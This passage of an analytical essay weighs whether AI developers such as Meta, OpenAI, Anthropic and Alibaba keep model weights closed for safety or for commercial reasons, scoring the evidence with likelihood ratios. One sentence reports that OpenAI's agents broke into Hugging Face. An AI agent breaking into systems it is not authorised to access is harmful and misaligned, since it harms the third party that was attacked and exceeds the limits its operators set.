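|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
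| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Operational tasks, such as planning | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| **All tasks** | **30 of 44** | **29 of 44** |

(Meta gives Muse Spark's biological result as 53% in one passage, but eight of 16 is 50%, the figure Meta uses elsewhere.) The other two open models did much worse, and neither solved any chemical tasks. Meta's tests could therefore distinguish weak models from strong ones, but they showed almost no difference between Muse Spark and a model that anyone could download.

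A developer can still have good reasons not to publish a second dangerous model. If ten developers each release a model that adds one success in the example above, together they add ten, though each could truthfully say that its own release added very little. Meta moved in this direction when it revised its framework. In version 1.1, a model got the top rating if the threat scenario would not occur without it, which is close to a test of marginal risk. Under version 2, the test is whether the model could be a material factor, so a model can rate high while adding hardly anything to what is already available.

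So the small measured difference doesn't contradict the rating. It counts against the safety explanation only if Meta bases its publication decisions on marginal risk. Meta gave no sign of doing so in April, but it used that reasoning for Muse Glimmer in August.

### What similar totals can hide

Two models with nearly equal totals may have solved different tasks. An attacker who can use both cares about the tasks that only the new model can solve, and the totals don't show how many there are. Meta's breakdown of the results by stage implies that Muse Spark reached the mark on at least two and at most 12 tasks where the open model did not. Publishing the weights would have added little if the number is two, but if it is 12, more than a quarter of the obstacles would have become easier to pass for the first time.

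A single task can also matter more than its share of the total, because making a weapon takes a series of steps and failing at any one of them stops the attempt. One stage of the chemical series had only one task, and Muse Spark reached the mark while the open model did not. That difference may be due to chance, but an average across tasks would hide it even if it were real.

The scoring also hides differences, because an answer that earned 51% of the points counts the same as one that earned 95%. Meta used the strongest open model to grade every answer, including its own. If that model favours its own style of answer, Muse Spark's lead would look smaller than it was. Meta also ran the tasks without tools such as internet access, and called the results a lower bound. If Muse Spark uses tools better than the open model does, the gap in practice would be wider.

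These objections justify treating the marginal risk as uncertain, but they don't show that it was large, and some of the errors could mean it was smaller than estimated. If a company kept a model's weights closed because of the danger that publishing them would add, it could settle much of the question by reporting how many tasks its model solved that no downloadable model did. It could do that without describing the tasks.

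### Muse Glimmer and the rule for small models

Meta published the weights of the small Muse Glimmer in August 2026. According to the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework's requirements therefore did not apply, but Meta assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it "moderate or lower" in every domain.

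Meta measured only the chemical and biological risk. It inferred Glimmer's ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from Muse Spark, a stronger model that had received the same ratings in April. This reasoning would be sound for a closed model, but Meta had rated Muse Spark on the assumption that users would not have its weights, and anyone can download Glimmer and retrain it. The card reports no test of a deliberately retrained version. The risk is probably small, since a 30-billion-parameter model would be of little use in a serious attack, but Meta did not account for the difference in access to weights, which version 2 singles out for open releases.

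Meta based its chemistry and biology assessment on marginal risk. It reported that Glimmer was roughly in line with other open models of its size and weaker than the larger ones, and concluded that the model was unlikely to enable new threats. The scores support the comparison. On six tests of chemical and biological knowledge, Glimmer averaged 62%, against 65% for Google's Gemma 4 31B, nearly 60% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and 70% for Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3.

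### Does one rule cover all the releases?

We can use the same six tests to compare Meta's models with the best rival that people could download. We calculated the averages below from Meta's figures. They are rough, since the tests differ in difficulty and Meta may not have run them the same way each time.

| Meta's model | Average on six tests | Meta's rating for chemistry and biology | Weights |
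|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 57% | None published | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.0, April 2026 | 70% | High | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | 72% | High | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | 62% | Moderate or lower | Published |

In every row up to August, Meta published the models that scored lower and closed the ones it rated high. Commercial motives would produce the same pattern, so the pattern has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

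The October 2026 release is harder to explain by risk thresholds. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as version 1.2 of the model that Meta had kept closed in April. Between the two versions, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) kept the high rating for chemistry and biology and added that Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity. The model's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 65% to 93%. A month later Meta announced that it would publish version 1.2. If a high rating was enough to keep the weights private in April, something other than the model's abilities must have changed before that announcement.

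Competition is one possible explanation. In April, Kimi K2.5, the strongest open model that Meta named in these six tests, averaged 65%, five points behind Muse Spark. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, averaged 70%, the same as the April version of Muse Spark and less than two points behind version 1.1. By this measure, the marginal risk of releasing the Muse Spark family had fallen to almost zero. But competition from a free model is also a commercial reason to reopen, and on the 44 tasks closest to a real attack, an open model had already matched Muse Spark in April.

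Better safeguards are another possible explanation. The open version had extra safety training, and the attack success rate on one test of resistance to manipulation had fallen from 25% for version 1.0 to 0.5% for version 1.1. But that test measures attacks by people who send requests to the model, and anyone with a downloaded copy can retrain it instead. According to PyTorch, Meta released the weights with support for two kinds of further training, which made retraining easier. These tools have many honest uses, but the assumption behind Meta's April assessment no longer held.

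The rule may also have changed. Mint reports that the model passed release criteria derived from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", but neither version of the policy has that name. It may be a new title for version 2, or a third version. If it is a third version, comparing its terms for open release with April's would show whether the danger fell or Meta lowered its standard.

The best evidence would be a worst-case test of the kind that version 2 requires before an open release, which could appear in the full evaluation report Meta has promised on Muse Spark Open. If 70% of safety-minded companies and 30% of commercial ones would include such a test, finding one would give a likelihood ratio of 2.3 and raise a 50% probability that Meta is safety-minded to 70%. If the report has no such test, the ratio would be 0.43 and the probability would fall to 30%.

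### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran this kind of test on its gpt-oss models before it released them on 5 August 2025. In July, Sam Altman postponed the release, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. The delay lasted a few weeks and did OpenAI little harm, so it is weak evidence by itself. The test results are more useful.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, assuming a determined attacker would do the same. The retrained model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the threshold at which its policy requires strong safeguards. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased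 what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Outside experts reviewed the method, and an internal advisory group concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the "High" threshold.

This answers four of the five questions well. OpenAI had last revised its policy in April 2025, nearly four months before the release, so the rule came first. It measured the relevant abilities, assessed a release of the weights specifically, and compared the result with models people could already download. If eight in ten safety-minded companies and four in ten commercial ones would have done the same, the ratio is 2, which would move someone from 50% to 67% on whether safety affects OpenAI's decisions about publishing weights. Some of this work also protected OpenAI's reputation, which would have suffered badly if someone had used its first open language model since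 GPT-2 in an attack.

OpenAI does less well on the fifth question. Its threshold explains why it felt able to publish gpt-oss, but not why it has kept other models closed. It rated GPT-4o below "High" in 2024 and later published gpt-oss, which was stronger at many tasks, but it did not publish GPT-4o's weights. GPT-4o can also speak and handle images, which raises worries about impersonation that the thresholds don't cover. But if two in ten safety-minded companies and seven in ten commercial ones would keep such a model closed, the likelihood ratio is 0.29, and the probability that danger explains the closure falls from 50% to 22%. A company can apply its threshold honestly to the few models it considers publishing without ever considering the rest.

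### Closing a model with no threshold to cross

Some developers kept models closed before they had published any risk thresholds. Mistral began selling Mistral Medium as a closed model in December 2023, five months before it joined other companies in promising to set thresholds. Alibaba had published none when it launched Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. In these cases the first two questions can't be answered, so an outsider can only check whether comparable open models existed and what else the company published.

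A company without a policy may still have worried about the danger. A small one may have judged it informally, since a rule takes staff time to write. How much the missing policy counts as evidence depends on how common such policies were at the time. In 2023, if eight in ten safety-minded companies and nine in ten commercial ones had no thresholds, the likelihood ratio was 0.89, which lowers a 50% probability that the company was safety-minded only to 47%. By 2025, most of the large Western developers had published a policy. If three in ten safety-minded companies and six in ten commercial ones still lacked one, the ratio is 0.5, which lowers 50% to 33%. Even then, a company had no shared standard to copy when deciding whether to release an advanced model openly, and Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries.

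Because Alibaba has no written threshold, it could later call any profitable model too dangerous to publish and any unprofitable one safe without contradicting an earlier commitment. A company with a written threshold has to make its claim fit the rule or change the rule publicly.

### Companies that write and revise their own rules

That limit is weaker than it sounds, because Meta writes the rule, interprets its own test results and can revise the text. In version 1.1, Meta admitted that evaluation science could not yield definite numbers for how much a model helps an attacker, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. Version 2 contains more numbers. For example, a model that solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category must undergo harder tests before Meta can rule out a high rating. But Meta labels several of the figures as illustrations, and the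 chemical and biological rating still depends on judgement.

Under Meta's second version, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk rate the models. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the laboratory that builds them. He may rate them conscientiously, but he has an interest in the result. His remark to Bloomberg described a rating he had helped assign, so the remark and the rating are largely one piece of evidence. Anyone who has already adjusted their estimate for the remark should adjust it very little for the rating.

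A company that wants to sell access and keep the weights can be tempted to rate its models too high. Under version 2, a high rating lets Meta launch a product with safeguards while making it very hard to publish the weights. A commercial company would want both results, and the rating gives it a respectable reason to keep the weights closed. Under version 1.1, read literally, the same rating would have blocked the product too, so a company closing its weights for profit would have had a strong reason to avoid it. By changing the rule the day before the launch, Meta made its high rating weaker evidence that safety was its motive. If eight in ten safety-minded companies and six in ten commercial ones would have given Muse Spark that rating under version 2, the ratio is 1.33. Under version 1.1, perhaps only three in ten commercial companies would have done so, and the ratio would have been 2.7.

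The revision may still have been made in good faith. A rule that treats an app with filters the same as a file that anyone can retrain is crude, and a careful company would want to separate them. Meta also published a change log stating that "Do not release" had become "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI was similarly open in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Announced changes are easier to interpret than silent ones, and readers can prepare for both by saving dated copies. AGORA, a public archive of AI policies, has a copy of Meta's first version for comparison.

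A rule is stronger evidence of motive if it has made the developer give up a launch, a large customer or a profitable feature than if it has only forbidden things the developer had no wish to do.

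## Comparing a company's policy demands with its interests

AI developers also ask governments to regulate the whole industry. A company that keeps its own weights closed may ask for limits on open models because it fears what people would do with those models, or because it wants less competition. The request is evidence of one motive only if a company with the other motive would have asked for something else.

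### When a costly rule raises profits

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains how a company can gain from a rule that raises costs across its industry. A company that cuts prices to drive out rivals loses money straight away. If it raises their costs instead, they have to charge more or sell less, and the company can raise its own price without waiting for anyone to go bankrupt. For example, an industry-wide wage agreement can help a mechanised firm whose rivals need more workers to produce the same output.

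Raising rivals' costs is sure to pay if

rise in the price at which the company can sell its current output > rise in its own average cost

Suppose a developer of closed models sells 100 units of access at a price of 10, and the government makes safety tests compulsory. The developer already runs most of the tests, so they add 0.2 to its cost per unit, compared with 2 for its rivals. The market price rises by 1, so the developer earns 0.8 more per unit, or 80 in all. If the tests had added 1.5 to its own cost per unit, it would have earned 50 less, and a purely commercial company would have lobbied against the rule.

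Safety-minded and commercial companies would be about equally likely to support a rule that binds only their rivals, so supporting one is little evidence of a company's motives. Supporting a rule that also binds the company itself is stronger evidence, but only if the company can expect to lose money from the rule after counting its effect on rivals.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol that day. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. A politician could vote for such a law, quote the Baptists and please both groups.

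The bootleggers' support doesn't show that the Baptists were insincere or that the law was bad. To tell Baptists from bootleggers, an observer has to find a detail on which they would disagree. For example, a Baptist would want the police to arrest bootleggers. Similarly, a developer that fears misuse should want limits on any model that could cause the same harm, including its own.

In the summer of 2026 people disputed who the Baptists were. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that some supporters of open weights suspected AI safety groups of leading the opposition, but most of these groups had stayed neutral. The blog's author was neutral too, partly because he expected governments to restrict open models after the first serious misuse and thought campaigning earlier would waste political capital.

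Supporters of open weights also had a mix of principled and self-interested reasons. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), said Mozilla had signed a letter supporting open weights because it believed in the substance. Nvidia, which sells more chips when more companies run their own models, signed the same letter. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, found self-interest on every side, including among academics like himself, who need open models for their research.

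### Writing the prediction down first

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position. The table compares the position predicted this way for each of eight companies with what the company did about the letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models.

| Company | How it earns money | Predicted position | What it did in July 2026 |
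|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Against limits | Signed at the start |
| Hugging Face | A platform for sharing models | Against limits | Signed at the start |
| Replit | Tools built on other companies' models | Against limits | Signed at the start |
| Microsoft | Cloud hosting, plus a stake in OpenAI | Mostly against limits | Signed at the start |
| Meta | Advertising and, since 9 July, access to closed models | Unclear | Signed at the start |
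| Google | Advertising, cloud hosting and closed models | Unclear | Signed within days |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | For limits | Signed within days |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | For limits | Didn't sign, but opposed a ban |

The first four companies acted as we would expect from their revenue, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they believed the letter. OpenAI departed from that expectation by signing, and Anthropic partly departed from it by opposing a ban.

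Making the prediction first matters because a clever observer can explain almost any position by self-interest. Axios noted that restrictions on open models could raise the cost of AI, slow its adoption and so hurt the closed developers too. An observer could therefore say that OpenAI wanted a larger market if it opposed limits, or higher prices if it favoured them, and a test that counts both explanations as confirmation can't fail.

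### Who signed the letter, and when

The dispute began after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model came close to the best American ones, and the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models. On 22 July a group representing 179 startups wrote to the White House to defend access to those models, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the larger industry letter as first issued on 24 July. Its 25 signatories do not include OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy, has more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but still not Anthropic. The text differs only in punctuation, so the later signatories accepted the original terms. Neither copy shows when they joined, but Axios reports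 that OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July.

OpenAI's apparent change of sides within a week was smaller than the headline of Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* suggests. The article, which appears to date from just before the letter, reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But it also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework for evaluating new models. On 23 July, the day before the letter, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

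Some of the suspicion arose from comments by Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI that summer to work on its frontier AI policy. Ball wrote that the administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to make Chinese models legally risky to use. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ball replied that he had not been recommending the policy, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). His other arguments were partly commercial. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) criticised him for claiming both that the frontier remained valuable and that open weights would remove the investment needed to reach it.

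### What OpenAI's signature was worth

OpenAI gave up very little by signing. The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but none of them promised to publish anything. They also agreed that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern, which suited OpenAI because it had been warning about distillation.

The company also had reasons to want the goodwill. Its agents had just broken into Hugging Face, one of the original signatories, and Ball's posts had angered both Sacks and a senior Pentagon official. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies could offer. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and if officials could restrict Chinese models, they might later restrict OpenAI's models too.

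OpenAI's signature counts slightly against safety as the reason it keeps its own weights closed. The letter describes openness as possibly "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", and says that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models adds to the risk. A company that kept its weights closed for safety reasons would hesitate to sign that. If 30% of developers that keep weights closed for safety would have signed, and 50% of those that do so for commercial reasons, the likelihood ratio for safety is 0.6, which lowers a 50% probability to 38%.

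By the same estimates, seven in ten safety-minded developers and five in ten commercial ones would have refused to sign, as Anthropic did. That ratio of 1.4 raises the probability that Anthropic is safety-minded from 50% to 58%. The shift is small because a letter in favour of open weights was also bad for Anthropic's business.

### What Anthropic asked for instead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post the company published on 27 July that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He then asked for three other measures.

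| Position | Who would bear the cost | Likely effect on Anthropic's business |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on Chinese open models | Anthropic, which keeps its competitors | Harmful |
| Tighter controls on chips sold to China | Chinese developers and chip sellers | Helpful |
| A crackdown on industrial-scale distillation | Developers who train on its outputs | Helpful |
| Compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models | Every leading developer, including Anthropic | Unclear |

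The chip and distillation measures don't help identify a company's motive. Amodei may well fear a Chinese military lead, as he has said for years, but a company that only wanted weaker competitors would also have asked for both measures.

Amodei's opposition to a ban is better evidence of his motives, because a ban is the policy that his company's revenue gave him the most reason to support. He acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Still, he risked little by saying so, and dozens of companies had already opposed a ban. Astral Codex Ten adds that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, Amodei's support for harmless open models may soon apply to few of the strong ones.

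Amodei said he disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories were more cautious than that, and wrote that openness "may be" an important path to safety. They had a good example in Hugging Face, which used open models on its own computers to analyse the logs of an attack on it after commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons. Amodei's example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly while a defence takes years. But his third measure, a compulsory test before release, conflicts with the letter more directly because it would restrict any open model that failed it.

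Compulsory tests would bind Anthropic, but they could also be the kind of rule that Salop and Scheffman described. Anthropic already tests its models, while a developer of open models would find the same standard harder to meet because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. The demand is more convincing because Anthropic kept making it after government controls had disrupted its own business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in June the administration imposed export controls that took the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic disputed how serious the underlying security flaw was, but it still asked for a regulator that would screen advanced models before release.

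The comparison is cleaner in Massachusetts, where OpenAI and Anthropic supported different versions of the same bill. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Both companies sell closed models, so protecting that business doesn't explain why Anthropic chose the stricter version. If 60% of safety-minded companies and 20% of commercial ones would choose it, the likelihood ratio is 3, which raises a 50% probability that Anthropic is safety-minded to 75%. The choice is evidence that Anthropic is cautious in general, but weaker evidence of why it keeps its weights private.

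California's SB 53 is similar evidence. Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse it, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. The law's strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would do little to keep out startups.

### Did Sacks show that Anthropic wanted capture?

In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, Sacks accused the company of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". The press report just cited objected that a sophisticated strategist probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. In July 2026, Sacks said on a podcast that the company "doesn't want to have the competition" (ChinaTechNews, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

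Amodei responded to the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban by saying that protecting his company from competition "has never been my goal". On the podcast, Sacks had objected to people calling Chinese models "tainted" by intellectual property theft, because he thought the label would scare American developers away from building on them. Anthropic does want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, so Amodei's denial only partly answered Sacks.

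Sacks relied mainly on the match between Anthropic's demands and its interests. The two do match, but they would also match for a closed developer that sincerely feared open models. Krikorian notes that Amodei warned Congress about advanced open-source AI three years earlier, when open models were a much smaller threat to Anthropic's sales. Anthropic was already selling access to Claude by then, though, so its business model may have influenced his warning.

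The dispute continued after the letter. In August Amodei defended his company's approach to regulation in a rare post on X (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). In September he called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman agreed. Sacks replied that they should go ahead, since their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his reply.

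Sacks was right to ask for an act that would require the companies to sacrifice something, but his proposed test of slowing down is flawed. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to do it alone, because it would fall behind the other company and reduce the danger only a little. Sacks also wrote that slowing down would be good business, because the companies face lawsuits and their customers want reliable models. If so, a purely commercial company would slow down too, so neither slowing down nor refusing to would reveal much about motive.

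### When the government is the reason

A developer may also keep its weights closed because a government wants it to. In June, American government restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw models it had been selling. Anthropic publicly disputed the official reason, and restored access to Fable after it added safeguards and the government eased the controls. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported in July that Mythos was still limited to selected American organisations. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users in September is therefore weaker evidence of the company's own motives, since the government may have wanted the vetting too. This doesn't apply to the company's decision to restrict the model in April, which came two months before the government acted.

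In China the pressure was less visible. Outlook India, relaying Reuters, reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 17 July President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference to "encourage open-source", but warned about AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China (2026).

On 16 October the ministry published a draft list of export controls covering 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the weights of models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the final rules were still to come, but exporters had to register transfers of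 the listed technologies immediately. The ministry also promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source technology, so the draft didn't amount to an order to keep weights closed.

If the state caused a closure, we would expect several signs that a company's own choice would not produce:

- Developers in the same country close their weights at about the same time, while similar companies elsewhere don't.
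- They publish models just below the legal threshold and withhold those just above it.
- Chinese customers can still obtain the weights, because an export rule restricts only foreigners. A company protecting its sales would withhold them from both.
- Developers remove old weights from download sites. This has little commercial value, since other people already have copies, but it would show obedience.
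- Releases resume when the government relaxes the rule or grants a licence.

Continued API sales wouldn't help distinguish the explanations. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the ministry said the restrictions would not cover access to certain AI services through APIs, and a commercially motivated company would keep selling that access anyway.

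Alibaba's decision in November to keep Qwen4-Max closed is partly consistent with state pressure. It came a month after the draft appeared, and The Straits Times gives the model's predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, as an example of a model above the draft's size threshold. But Alibaba had published Qwen3.8-Max's weights in August, after the ministry's talks, so the talks alone hadn't prevented that release. Alibaba had also kept nearly all its earlier Max models closed without any such rule.

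Other companies' behaviour fits less well. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* suggested watching for developers that stop publishing their best models and for open models with limits required by the government. When Alibaba kept a top model private in the spring, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs, and Transpacifica concluded that Alibaba was following its own strategy. In the autumn, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking abilities, and Tencent made similar cuts to its Hy4 model before release, according to The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*. The government may therefore have influenced what the published models could do more than whether companies published them.

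Suppose seven in ten companies in Moonshot's position would have published their weights if Alibaba had closed its model for its own reasons, and three in ten if the government had pressed the industry to close. Moonshot's release then has a likelihood ratio of 0.43 for state pressure, which lowers the probability of such pressure from 50% to 30%. The estimate would be higher if officials had spoken privately to Alibaba alone, since its competitors' releases would then be weak evidence of what officials told it.

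Even if the government did cause the closure, we would still need to infer its motive. The ministry cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, and The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports the view that limits make sense only if security matters more than commerce. But the same draft would control 12 solar technologies, in an industry where China leads. Fear of misuse does little to explain the solar controls, so the government was probably also trying to keep China's technical lead.

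## Combining the evidence into a judgement

To judge why a company closed a model, an observer has to combine several kinds of evidence. Multiplying likelihood ratios is a start, but it can mislead. Each ratio compares only two explanations, while the reason could be safety, commerce, both or neither. Multiplying is also correct only if each ratio rests on separate evidence.

### A worked case

This example uses a hypothetical developer in much the same position as Meta was with Muse Spark. It used to publish the weights of its main models, but it has kept its newest and strongest one closed. Outsiders know that the model crossed a risk threshold in the company's own policy, that the company did not test what people could do with a downloaded copy, and that a few months later it published the weights of a much smaller model. Every probability in this example is an assumption, so a reader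 who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

The starting probabilities, or priors, describe what an observer believes before learning those three facts. Commerce alone gets 0.4, because many companies keep products private for profit and this one plans to charge for access. The case where either reason would have sufficed gets 0.3, because a model near the frontier tends to be both dangerous and valuable. Safety alone gets 0.2. The case where the company needed both reasons gets 0.1, because each reason would have to be too weak on its own, which is unlikely for a company's best model.

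The observer then estimates how probable each fact would be under each explanation. A company that feared publishing a model would usually have test results that supported the fear, so the observer gives the crossed threshold a probability of 0.95 under every explanation in which safety was sufficient or necessary for keeping the weights closed. The probability is still 0.4 under commerce alone, because a strong model can cross a threshold at a company that would have kept it closed anyway.

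The missing test is harder to judge. A company that would publish a harmless model has a good reason to find out how dangerous the weights are, so skipping the test gets a probability of 0.3 if safety was the only reason for keeping them closed and 0.4 if both reasons were needed. The test is less useful to a company that would keep the model closed whatever the result, so skipping it gets 0.5 if either reason was enough and 0.7 if commerce was the only reason. Publishing the small model gets 0.6 or 0.5, depending on the explanation, because almost any company might do it.

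| | Safety alone sufficed | Commerce alone sufficed | Either sufficed | Both were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (assumed) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model crossed the threshold (assumed) | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Company didn't test an open release (assumed) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Company later opened a smaller model (assumed) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product of the four numbers | 0.0342 | 0.0560 | 0.0855 | 0.0228 |
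| **Probability after the evidence** | **0.17** | **0.28** | **0.43** | **0.11** |

For safety alone, the product is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0342. The four products add up to 0.1985. Dividing each by that total gives the bottom row, whose entries add up to slightly less than 1 because of rounding.

The most probable explanation is now that either reason, commerce or safety, would have been enough on its own. The evidence has raised the probability that safety was sufficient or necessary from 0.60 to 0.72. The probability that commerce alone explains the decision, and safety made no difference, has fallen from 0.40 to 0.28, which is still more than one chance in four.

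### Why the probability that safety was indispensable barely moves

Safety concerns were necessary to the decision if the company would have published the model had its staff judged it harmless. This holds in two of the four columns, "safety alone" and "both needed". Their combined probability was 0.30 before the evidence and 0.29 after it.

Adding the facts one at a time shows what happened.

| Evidence so far | Safety was indispensable | Commerce alone sufficed |
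|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Crossed threshold | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Crossed threshold, no test of an open release | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| All three facts | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The crossed threshold is strong evidence against commerce alone, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three explanations, because it had a probability of 0.95 under each. Half of the probability that commerce alone lost went to the case where either reason sufficed, and in that case the company would have kept even a harmless model closed. The missing test then brought the probability that the company would have published a harmless model back down, because a missing test was least likely at companies that would have done so. Publishing the small model hardly changed the probabilities.

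To change this figure much further, the observer needs a different kind of evidence, ideally how the company treats a harmless model that customers would pay for. We assume that a company would keep such a model closed with probability 0.1 if safety was indispensable to its decisions and 0.6 if it wasn't. If the company does keep one closed, the probability that safety was indispensable falls from 0.29 to 0.06. If it publishes one, the probability rises to 0.48. This one observation would therefore change the probability more than the other three combined, even though the crossed threshold looks like the most serious evidence in the case.

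Such observations are rare. Mistral came close to providing one when it sold a 3-billion-parameter model for phones without publishing the weights. Meta has kept image and video models closed, but worries about fake pictures could also explain that.

### Changing the assumptions

People start with different views of AI companies, so a verdict should show how much it depends on those views. The table keeps the likelihoods the same and changes the priors, which are listed in the same order as before.

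| Starting view | Priors (assumed) | Safety was indispensable | Safety was sufficient or needed | Most probable explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.60 → 0.72 | Either sufficed (0.43) |
| No opinion | 0.25 each | 0.50 → 0.48 | 0.75 → 0.83 | Either sufficed (0.35) |
| Sceptical | 0.05, 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.30 → 0.44 | Commerce alone (0.56) |
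| Trusting | 0.50, 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.90 → 0.93 | Safety alone and either sufficed (0.41 each) |
| Original, with the last two swapped | 0.20, 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.60 → 0.70 | Both were needed (0.37) |

Everyone becomes more confident that safety was sufficient or needed, and the sceptic's confidence rises the most. But the sceptic and the trusting observer still disagree about whether safety was indispensable. The gap between them narrows only from 50 percentage points to 41, so the evidence resolves little of their disagreement.

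The observer in the bottom row has the same opinion as the original one about safety alone and commerce alone. They differ only about what happens when both reasons are present. One thinks each reason was probably strong enough by itself, and the other thinks each was probably too weak. This difference moves the final figure from 0.29 to 0.55. People rarely state which of these they believe, so two observers who agree that "both safety and business played a role" may be making very different forecasts.

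The likelihoods should get the same treatment, starting with those for the crossed threshold. The figures of 0.95 and 0.4 suit a company that did not change its rule, but Meta changed its. With the earlier estimates for Meta's own rating, 0.8 and 0.6, the probability of commerce alone ends at 0.41, almost where it started, and the probability that safety was indispensable is 0.24. The increase from 0.60 to 0.72 in the example therefore depends almost entirely on how hard it would have been for a company with only commercial motives to get the same rating.

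### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying assumes that each fact adds something new. If a company announces that its model is dangerous and a newspaper reports the announcement, the observer has one item of evidence, because the newspaper would have run the story whether or not the company was sincere. The correct rule for two items A and B is

P(A and B, given the explanation) = P(A, given the explanation) × P(B, given the explanation and A)

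Once we have taken the announcement into account, the newspaper's report of it is about equally probable under every explanation, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and it has almost no effect on the judgement.

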